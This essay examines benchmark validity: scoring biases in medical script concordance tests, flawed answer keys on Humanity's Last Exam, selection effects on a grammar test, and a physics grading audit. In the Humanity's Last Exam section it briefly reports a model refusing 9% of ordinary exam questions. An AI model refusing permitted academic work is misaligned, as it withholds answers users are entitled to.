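Script concordance items fit the definition of judgement better than ordinary exam questions, because the examinee has to weigh an inconclusive finding. But an examinee can still lose points for not knowing a fact. In the stroke example, an examinee may know that some oestrogen pills can raise the risk of a stroke, but not that very little of the oestrogen in a low-dose cream reaches the bloodstream. That examinee might sensibly answer +1, while a doctor who knew both facts would probably answer 0.

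Pittman writes that the gap between models and doctors was in judgement, not factual knowledge. The scores alone cannot establish that. Researchers would need to ask each model separately about the facts behind each item, then look at its scores on the items where it knew all the facts.

The labels on the scale may cause some errors too. In the version that Lubarsky and colleagues show, the middle three answers describe how the new finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, but −2 and +2 describe how likely the diagnosis is after the finding. If the case already makes a stroke almost certain and the new finding is irrelevant, 0 is correct because the likelihood hasn't changed. But +2 is also literally true, so a model that chose it might have judged the case well.

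Human experts can misread the scale as well. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of exams in German-speaking countries, calls this a critical weakness of the five-point version and notes that some researchers recommend three points instead. But random guessing scores higher on a three-point scale. When Lubarsky and colleagues simulated it on three real tests, it scored 36–43% with five points and 44–54% with three.

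### Does agreeing with a panel show good judgement?

A script concordance test scores examinees against the opinions of an expert panel. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion and not with an outside standard. If the panel members share a bad habit, examinees with the same habit score higher.

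In an invented example, a patient with back pain is worried about cancer but has no warning signs, and the test-taker must judge whether that worry should make the doctor more willing to order a scan. Most of the panel might choose +1 at a hospital where scans are cheap and routine, while most of the panel at another hospital might choose 0. A model that gave the same answer at both hospitals would lose credit at one, and the test could not show which panel was right.

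McCoy and colleagues reduced this problem by using ten datasets, so no single hospital's habits could dominate the score. But the comparison with doctors may still be unfair. Students and residents who take a test written at their own institution have probably learned from the panel members or their colleagues, while a model has to match the habits of ten different groups. And if any of the 300 attending physicians also sat on the panels, their votes would have helped set the answer key.

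One defence of panel scoring is that experts disagree. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests* argues that panel scoring reflects the variety and uncertainty of medical practice. If three out of ten good doctors would choose 0, giving that answer no credit would wrongly imply that the matter was settled.

Defenders also point out that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, fourth-year students averaged 68.9% and third-year students 64.0%. In another comparison, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4% and 105 students 64.9%. This is some evidence that the test measures a skill doctors acquire, but doctors also acquire local habits, which would raise their scores too.

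Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, tested more directly whether the answers that earned credit were soundly reasoned. They asked 209 students to explain their answers and compared the explanations with the panel's reasoning. Researchers could do the same with models, although a model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer.

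### Rewards for staying in the middle

A more technical objection is that examinees can gain points by avoiding strong answers. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed one test and found that an examinee who answered 0 to every item would have outscored most of the real examinees. They therefore could not recommend scoring by the panel's spread of answers.

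That test had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three tests with panels of 16 to 42 members:

| Test | Random guessing | Always answering 0 | Average real examinee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 35.8% | 52.2% | 59.3% |
| Neurology | 35.9% | 53.2% | 67.9% |
| General surgery | 42.6% | 51.7% | 68.1% |

An examinee who always answered 0 would have scored below average on all three tests, but would have matched the medical students' average of 51.6% on the radiation oncology test. The real examinees didn't seem to use this strategy, since they answered 0 no more often than the experts did.

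The models in McCoy's study did not benefit from this loophole either, because they did the opposite and lost points. A model that hedged more might have scored higher without understanding medicine any better. The panel's most common answer was 0 on 24–29% of the items in the three tests above, similar to the share of irrelevant findings in McCoy's study. If always answering 0 would also earn about 52% in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did no better than an examinee could without reading the questions.

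A model could get the direction of every shift right and still score poorly because it exaggerated the size of the shifts and rarely left a diagnosis unchanged, so a low score does not show that Gemini knew no medicine. Such overreaction would be a real fault for a doctor using the model, but a narrower one than being unable to reason about patients. The models' tendency to react to irrelevant findings is therefore better evidence of poor judgement than their total scores.

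Lubarsky and colleagues suggest closing the loophole by limiting items on which most experts choose 0 to less than a tenth of the test. These items test whether an examinee can ignore irrelevant information, which was the models' main weakness. Limiting them would make the test harder to game, but would probably also raise the models' scores even if the models had not improved.

### Newer tests of clinical reasoning

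A study by Arya Rao and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, scored 21 models on five parts of clinical reasoning, using cases that unfold in stages. HealthDay (2026) reports that models failed more than 80% of the time when listing the possible diagnoses early in a case, but less than 40% of the time when naming the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

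Both this result and McCoy's show that models do better when the information is complete. But listing possible diagnoses is a different task from weighing one finding, and the score depends on how the grader treats a list that is too short or too long.

How lists are marked matters even more in another 2026 study, by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes the study, which compared physicians with o1-preview, the model that scored 58% on the script concordance items. On questions about managing a patient, o1-preview scored 89% and physicians 34%.

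*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the blogger allenlimd, attributes much of this lead to the grading. The scoring guide awarded points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that proposed nearly everything could collect most of the points, while a physician who ordered only the three tests a patient needed would score badly.

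## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models failed them

A generous scoring guide can raise a model's score, as allenlimd argues it did for o1-preview, and the choice of questions can lower it. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to classics, and its designers rejected questions that the leading models of 2024 could answer. This made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with mistakes in them.

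### How the questions were collected

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised the exam and invited experts around the world to write questions. Each question went to several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, before any reviewer looked at it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a question with a short written answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

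Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. Experts then reviewed these, and the organisers kept 2,500.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Questions that the models could answer won nothing, so contributors had a reason to look for questions that models failed, whatever the cause.

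Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to see that a research-level question is clear and looks difficult, but often not to find out whether the answer is right. GPQA had a stronger check, because its reviewers had to answer each question themselves. Humanity's Last Exam later asked the public to report errors and had students work through a sample of the questions.

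### Scores at launch and in 2026

When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Both models had helped to filter the questions, so their scores mostly reflect the choice of questions that models had failed, and don't show how capable the two models are in general. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They explain that the models scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

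Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, both released in 2026. Some of Fable 5's points came from Claude Opus 4.8, which answered the questions Fable 5 refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in a run that ended at 53%. If Opus 4.8 got half of those right, it contributed four or five percentage points. Without Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would have lost those points for refusing to answer, which is little evidence of whether it knew the answers.

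*Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and they re-marked an answer as wrong if the model had apparently found it on such a site. The gain of about eight points therefore suggests that some of the failures without tools came from missing facts or calculation errors.

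### How the filter concentrates mistakes

Suppose a contributor asks for the capital of Australia and enters "Sydney" as the answer. Every model says "Canberra", so the filter marks them all wrong and passes the question on as hard. If the contributor had entered "Canberra", the filter would have rejected the question.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 are flawed, and the models fail all 50. Of the 950 sound questions, the models solve 80%, or 760, and the filter removes those. That leaves 190 sound questions and 50 flawed ones. The filter alone has raised the flawed share from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240).

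In general, if a share e of the submitted questions is flawed and models solve a share p of the sound ones, then:

flawed share after selection = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the flawed questions, all of which survive. The bottom adds the sound questions that the models got wrong. If 5% of submissions are flawed, the share after selection depends heavily on how good the models are:

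| Sound questions the models solve | Flawed share after selection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

Using the same filter with a much stronger model would produce a worse test, even if the contributors were equally careful. If the model were 99% accurate, most of the "hard" questions would be faulty.

In about 19% of attempts (13,000 out of 70,000), contributors to Humanity's Last Exam submitted a question that the models failed. An error rate of 3% would be respectable in most collections of difficult questions. But if 3% of these attempts were flawed and the models failed all of them, flawed questions would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. This is a rough estimate, because contributors could reword a question and try again, and the reviewers presumably removed some of the bad ones.

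Models sometimes pass flawed questions, although the formula assumes that they always fail them. A model that makes the same mistake as the question's writer will match a wrong key, and a model can often interpret an ambiguous question as its writer intended. If the models had matched the key on ten of the 50 flawed questions in the example, 17% of the selected questions would be flawed instead of 21%.

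### The audit of chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then audited the text-only questions in both subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI analysis. In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the questions, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

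The best-known example asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson, element 118, which is below radon in the periodic table. Physicists first made it in 2002, an atom or so at a time, and each atom lasted about a thousandth of a second. Chemists expect that a larger amount would be a reactive solid, not a noble gas. A model that answers "radon", the rarest noble gas found in nature, is marked wrong.

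In the Hacker News thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that the question writers seemed to have "optimized for 'gotchas'" instead of deep questions. Trick questions are a separate problem from wrong answers. Even if everybody agreed that oganesson counts as a noble gas, the question about it would mainly test whether the solver remembers when physicists made it and suspects a trick. Choosing questions only because models fail them does not separate deep questions from trick questions, and trick questions are much quicker to write.

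Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. Using a process with several reviewers, they estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of questions across the whole exam, and on about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. When they relied on a single expert for each question in the subset, which they note is closer to what FutureHouse did, the rate rose to 25%.

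The number of reviewers therefore explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. A lone expert who objects to an answer may have misread the question or made a slip, as GPQA's experts admitted doing in a quarter of such cases. Using several reviewers here removed seven of the 25 points, a similar proportion. The remaining four points of the gap are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error.

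FutureHouse looked for conflict between answers and the published literature, while Phan and colleagues looked for disagreement among experts. A paper can contradict an answer that most experts would accept, because papers are sometimes wrong or describe different conditions. But reviewers can also persuade each other to drop a valid objection. The 18% is probably the better estimate of how often an answer is indefensible, though neither figure is small. If 15.4% of the exam is flawed and models lose all of those points, a score of 55.5% corresponds to about 66% on the sound questions.

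### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and repaired those they could. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They divided each item into the problem, the final answer and the rationale, or the question writer's worked solution.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each part. Several models also attempted every question eight times to show where their answers differed from the answer key. In-house experts then decided, passing a question unchanged only if they found no error in the problem or answer and no serious ambiguity.

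In the second stage, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable. The corrections had to preserve what each question was meant to test. Models also generated suggestions, and the in-house experts chose a final version or combined several. The team ended up with 668 questions that passed unchanged, 1,143 revised ones and 689 labelled uncertain.

Many revisions corrected only the rationale, which graders do not use, and the uncertain questions may be sound, so it would be wrong to call nearly three quarters of the exam faulty. The team could not settle the uncertain questions, often because they depended on unstated conventions or on specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked. Such cases were especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities.

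Roughly 26% of the questions in the text-only version of the exam had a correction to the problem or the answer, the two parts that can affect a mark. This estimate comes from GPT-5.2's scores, which rose by 38.0 points on those questions and 9.95 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected ones make up about 26% of the total (9.95 / 38.0). The results for four of the other models give the same percentage. Some corrections mattered more than others. In computer science, nearly all the faults in problem statements were in notation, formatting or terminology. Faulty answers were usually wrong outright, including 97% of those in biology and medicine.

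These are the scores for five of the models, before and after the revision:

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

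Every model did better on the corrected questions than on the revised exam as a whole, Grok by 14 points. This is to be expected, because the filter accepted a question with a correct answer key only if it was hard, but could accept a fairly easy question if its key was wrong. Once somebody fixed the key, the models could get the point.

Scores may also have risen because models took part in the repairs. If the experts tended to accept answers that several models agreed on, the new keys would favour the answers models usually give, and scores would rise even where the old key was right. Zhai and colleagues treated agreement between models as a clue rather than proof, and people made the final decisions, but a stricter test would have experts repair the questions without seeing any model's answer.

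Some corrections are easy to accept. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original answer located the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The nerve starts from a cluster of cells in the midbrain, and the revised answer is "midbrain". In mathematics, the team found that a formula was wrong by checking it against answers they worked out for small cases.

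Others are more debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second, usually smaller model draft text that the main model accepts or rejects. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if somebody checked the system by using the same model for both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can do the two jobs with slightly different rounding. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. But the question describes a practical check, and an engineer who ran it on real hardware might well see a figure slightly below 1. A model that gave this practical answer would now lose a point it would have gained on the original exam.

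Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were, because correct answers given with high confidence were marked wrong. Models give a confidence level with each answer, and graders compare these levels with how often the model is right. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

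### When the selected questions are sound

The effect of selection would remain even without any flawed questions. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) built a grammar test in 30 languages from sentences that models had failed on. They then tested the same models on sentences not chosen this way.

Three professional linguists for each language wrote sentences, some correct and some with a grammatical error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misclassified it, and the linguists were paid only for those that qualified. Humanity's Last Exam chose questions in a similar way, but the checks here were much stricter. The other two linguists reviewed each sentence without knowing which models had misclassified it, and either could have it removed by objecting. About 17% failed this review, some because they were duplicates. From the rest, the team took the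 hardest 100 in each language, half with errors.

One example the team published is the Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"). The last word has the wrong ending and should be "Thaimaahan". Three of the five models missed the error. The English sentences test points of grammar such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go".

The test asks a model whether each sentence contains an error. Scores run from −1 (every judgement wrong) to 1 (every judgement right), and guessing gives about 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36, meaning it judged about 68% of the sentences correctly. The median model scored −0.02. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that language models can hardly recognise bad grammar.

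Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 on a sample of sentences that linguists had also written and checked, but that the team had not selected for fooling models. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, scored 0.90 on this sample, up from 0.18 on the selected sentences. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, a score of 0.94 would mean about 97% right. The selected sentences reveal a weakness, because an educated Finnish speaker should know how to say "to Thailand". But the weakness covers a small set of difficult errors, and the low score does not show how often a model will miss a mistake in an ordinary document.

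Burkert and colleagues say this clearly in their results, but some of their broader conclusions go further than the evidence. They argue that models are much better at producing fluent text than at judging it. Part of their evidence is that models that translate well score near chance on grammar. But the translation scores come from sentences selected much less strictly, so part of that contrast comes from how the team built the two tests, and the gap might be small on ordinary errors.

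Selection also affects some models more than others. Qwen 3-235B scored −0.34, well below chance, although it was not one of the five models used to choose the sentences. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to blind spots it shares with those five. A sentence gets into the test when the usual judgement about it is wrong, so a model that makes the usual judgements will do worse than chance.

To measure this bias, the team rescored all the models on sentences that had qualified without the help of a given company's model. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. Two newer versions of xAI's Grok had lost points because an older Grok had helped to choose the sentences. Google's and OpenAI's models also helped to choose them, but those companies' scores barely changed (+0.02 and −0.01). A low score on a test built this way can therefore partly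 reflect which models the designers used as a filter, even when every question is sound and correctly marked.

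## Physics: experts regrade six benchmarks

Wrong answer keys and biased selection lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and Ansari and colleagues suspected a similar problem across physics benchmarks. In September 2026 the team, mostly at Yale University, published an audit of six of them, including CritPt and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

A mismatch between AI models' benchmark scores and their apparent ability in research prompted the study. GPT-5.6 Sol got less than half the marks on the exam's physics questions and about a third on CritPt. But AI models had by then helped to prove long-standing conjectures in mathematics, and physicists who used them for research found them much more capable than these scores implied.

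Three of the benchmarks resemble coursework or competition problems. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PRISM-Physics is more advanced, and PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on condensed matter theory, roughly the physics of solids and liquids), and CritPt. Every question in the six benchmarks is supposed to have one definite answer. The team left out questions with images.

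### How the audit worked

On four of the benchmarks, the team audited only answers that the original grader had rejected. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 502 questions from these four. It had one attempt at each question from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, and up to five at each question from HLE-Physics and PHYBench, stopping once the grader accepted an answer. The graders accepted an answer to 252 questions and rejected every answer to the other 250.

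Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejected answers. They saw the question, the answer key, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, and labelled each case as a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. A flawed item counted as a benchmark error whatever the model had answered. A missing assumption counted as a flaw only if the solver needed it and could not infer it from the question.

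| Benchmark | Rejected | Flawed item | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases, or 4.8%. That figure overstates the model's reliability, because on HLE-Physics and PHYBench the audit covered only questions the model had failed five times in a row. A question that a model solves one time in three has an 87% chance of being left out of such an audit.

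### Correct formulas marked wrong

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls sit on a smooth table, touching each other, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top and pushes them apart. Each ball weighs P, and the solver has to find the tension in the rope.

The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a horizontal force of P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3 times the rope's tension, so the tension is P/(3√6), as GPT-5.6 Sol answered. Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by √6 gives √6P/18, which is the form the answer key gives. Both are about 0.136P.

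PHYBench's grader gave the model zero. It uses Expression Edit Distance, which compares the structure of two formulas and can give partial credit if they are similar. But equal formulas can differ enough in structure to get no partial credit, as happened here. A program that substituted the same number for P in both formulas would have found that they matched.

PRISM-Physics also uses a rule-based grader. The grader gave the model zero on a four-part question about a diver entering the water, although the model's answers matched the key on all four parts and the reviewer noted that "the two responses are identical." The model wrote the equation of motion in terms of the diver's speed, while the key used the rate of change of depth, which is the same quantity. The model also wrote "x(t)" where the key had "x".

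On these two benchmarks, 88 of the 130 rejections (68%) were grader errors. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, where a language model does some or all of the marking, 7 of 120 (6%) were. One language-model grader rejected a correct formula for the force between the ends of a polymer, apparently because the answer included a minus sign to show that the force was attractive and a factor that equals 1 under the question's conditions.

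Grader errors can also change which model appears better. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After the audit, they scored 89.9% and 90.2%. The original 20-point gap probably came more from how the models write formulas than from how well they understand physics.

### Questions without a usable answer

Some answer keys were plainly wrong. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The keyed answer is −√2, but a cosine is never more than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and the fraction can't be either. The question's writer had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

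Other questions had no answer. One in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance, speed or other measurement. The model replied that the question could not be answered, but the answer key says 33 nanoseconds.

Missing conventions are harder to spot, because an expert may fill them in without noticing. One CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, to three decimal places, with the interaction strength set to 1. The model describes tiny quantum magnets, called spins, arranged on a honeycomb grid. Its energy is a sum over pairs of neighbouring spins, and each term multiplies two spins together.

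Physicists commonly write the value of a spin measured along an axis as either ±1 or ±½. Under the second convention, each product of two spins is a quarter as large, so the total energy is too. The problem did not specify a convention, so a solver could do all the physics correctly and still lose the point by choosing a different one from the answer key. The reviewer repaired the problem by writing out the energy formula in full.

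Zhu and colleagues had written that CritPt's problems state all symbols, conventions and units explicitly, but this problem did not. Reviewers found flaws in 21 of the 56 CritPt problems they checked and in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark.

### Scores before and after

The team dropped the flawed items it found in the first four benchmarks and, where it could, repaired those in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. It then ran the models on the revised sets and used a language model to mark every answer. The scores below are GPT-5.6 Sol's averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which averages five. The last column is calculated from the published figures and is deliberately harsh, giving the model no credit for any question missing from the second set.

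| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after | Score if missing questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 79% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 70% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 76% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 45% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 86% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 68% |

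On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the rise came from grading similar answers more sensibly. The model would have gained more than 50 points on each benchmark even if it had failed every question the team removed. The team removed only one question from CMT-Benchmark, so the rise there came almost entirely from the repairs.

HLE-Physics is different because the model's percentage rose without graders accepting more of its answers. They accepted 382 of 808 attempts before the audit and 365 of 464 (78.7%) afterwards. The percentage rose because the team removed 86 questions that the model kept failing. The higher figure is the better estimate only if the reviewers were right that those questions were flawed.

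### Why CritPt needs separate treatment

More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt's problems, based on their own research and at about the level of a warm-up exercise that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Most answers are long decimals or complicated formulas, so that a model cannot easily guess them. To prevent contamination, the designers published the solution to only one of the 71 problems. A program marks the answers, using special rules for different kinds of formula and test cases for answers written as code.

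GPT-5 had the best score at launch in 2025, with 5.7%, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that models were far from meeting the demands of real physics research.

The private answer key protected the benchmark from contamination, but it also made an ordinary audit impossible because the designers' server returns only a total score, without listing the rejected answers. Ansari and colleagues therefore asked specialists to check problems regardless of how the model had done on them, and to work out the solutions themselves. The team found suitable specialists for 56 of the 70 problems. They repaired 19 of the 21 flawed problems and dropped the other two.

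These repairs account for only about 5 points of the 55-point rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems in their original wording under the team's procedure. Repairing 19 problems and dropping two raised the score to 87.5%.

Even if the 14 unchecked problems were much harder than the rest, that would explain little of the difference in scores. The official server accepted 113 of the model's answers over five rounds. If all 113 were for the 56 problems that the specialists checked, the model's official score on those problems would still have been only 40% (113 out of 280).

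Tools may have helped more. The team ran GPT-5.6 Sol with tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt without tools. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% even though the team also tested it without tools.

The marking is therefore the most likely main cause, but it isn't clear whether the official marking or the new marking was wrong. The official program may reject correct answers, as the rule-based graders did on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, or the official key may contain mistakes. Ansari and colleagues think faults in the evaluation are the more likely explanation. But the new marking could also be too generous. Only one specialist checked each problem, and specialists could use AI tools as long as they verified the results. If a specialist missed an AI tool's mistake, the new key would contain it, and a model that made the same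 mistake would be marked correct.

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, gained less from the new marking than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its score rose from 5.4% to 28.2%, and the gap between the two models widened from 27 points to 59. A grader that accepted nearly any plausible answer would have narrowed the gap. Qwen had no tools, which explains some of the difference. The wider gap does not rule out mistakes that strong models share with specialists' AI tools, and the only way to find those would be to compare the new key with the official one, problem by problem.

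Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a separate correction of CritPt. Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 problem statements that were ambiguous, incomplete or contained typos. On this version, Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts per problem. That is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5%, but this may be a coincidence, because Anthropic was testing its own model, used another Claude model as the grader and gave Fable tools. Both teams concluded that more than a third of the problems they considered needed repair, and this agreement is more useful than the similar scores.

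Newer models score barely higher on the original version. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 35.7%. Sous (2026), one of the leaders of the Yale study, notes in the essay *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-6 Astra does no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 32%.

GPT-6 Astra did far better on another set of unpublished problems. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a benchmark by the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues, who asked other theorists for small findings they had never published. Each would take a leading physicist about a day to derive, and the model solved nearly 90% of them. Raju's problems may be easier than CritPt's, but a model that can solve problems that would take a leading theorist a day should manage more than a third of a set of warm-up exercises for graduate students.

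CritPt's designers have since released a revised version, CritPt v2, and Artificial Analysis lets models run code when they attempt it. Artificial Analysis now uses 40 of the benchmark's harder problems in its overall index of model ability. But the original scores still circulate. Epoch AI, for example, takes its CritPt results from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, so the same low figure on both sites is not independent confirmation.

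### How reliable were the reviewers?

Two reviewers labelled 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56 of them (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. The other 54 answers had only one reviewer.

The reviewers' disagreement rate was 29%, but most of the 56 disputes did not affect the main conclusion. In 34 of them, one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if all 22 were model errors and none was already among the 12, the total would be 34 out of 250, or 14%.

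The AI-written preliminary reviews are a bigger worry, because they could have influenced both reviewers in the same direction. If the AI review called a difficult question ambiguous, two busy students might both accept this, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The team could have measured the effect by hiding the AI review from one of the two students.

Any such bias would matter most for HLE-Physics. The reviewers judged 86 of its 202 questions (43%) to be flawed, counting only questions the model repeatedly failed. Phan and colleagues had estimated that 15.4% of questions were flawed in Humanity's Last Exam as a whole. Physics may well be worse than average, since Zhai and colleagues also found it especially hard to settle. But if the true rate in physics were 15.4%, about 31 questions would be flawed, and removing them would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47%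 to 56% at most. A model scoring 56% still fails almost half of the sound questions, compared with about a fifth at 79%.

### Answers the audit did not check

On the four benchmarks where reviewers checked only rejected answers, they skipped the 252 questions where the grader had accepted an answer. Some of those questions were probably flawed too, and the model got the point by matching a wrong answer key or guessing what the writer meant. Removing flawed questions only when the model fails them raises its score.

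Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound questions and 20 flawed ones. A model solves 60 of the sound questions, or 75%, and matches the answer key on ten of the flawed ones, so it scores 70%. Auditors who read only the 30 rejected answers will find ten flawed questions and remove them. The model now has 70 out of 90, or 78%, which is three points too high. If the auditors also read the accepted answers, they would remove the other ten flawed questions and get 75%.

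The bias in this example is small compared with the rises on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, but it could be a substantial part of the nine-point rise on UGPhysics. CritPt and CMT-Benchmark don't have this problem because specialists checked every question in the audited sets.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after are not strictly comparable, but they say the model often had a correct solution to a question with a wrong key, so they did not simply drop the questions it could not do. This is a fair point, and the question about the stars is an example. It would be stronger if they had counted such cases, because a question that is missing information has no correct solution.

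They also say that the repairs only corrected answer keys or added assumptions needed for a unique answer, without making the physics easier. The Kitaev repair fits that description. A repair to a CMT-Benchmark question about quantum magnets went a bit further. The question asks which of four statements are true. Reviewers specified that the magnets form a chain, but they also rewrote two of the statements, one of which had been false as worded and became true. The new question is better, but answering it correctly does not show that the model would have met the original writer's expectations.

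Nobody checked 14 of the CritPt problems, but the team argues that a score above 87% on the others suggests a full audit would also give a result well above 32%. The table supports this, because GPT-5.6 Sol would score 68% even if it failed every problem outside the final set, provided that the specialists' answers are right.

### What the model still got wrong

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of 462 questions. Nineteen of them were in HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three common kinds of mistake but do not report how many of the 45 fit each one.

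Sometimes the model answered a slightly different question. In one HLE-Physics item, the task is to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams that physicists use in calculations with quantum fields. In all four attempts the model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then gave the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so they need the reciprocals more often, which may be why the model added those instead. In a PHYBench problem about sodium light, the model used a wavelength that the question excluded.

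The model also overlooked cases that a question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark item includes the claim that a certain material is superconducting, meaning it carries current without resistance. The model accepted the claim in all four attempts. But the question allows for the case where electrons cannot hop from one site to the next, and so cannot carry a current.

The third kind of mistake was applying a correct result where it does not hold, as the model did with the projectile that explodes in flight. In another problem, the model took a minus sign from a published paper in three of its four attempts. The paper was right, but it calculated a related quantity that has a different sign.

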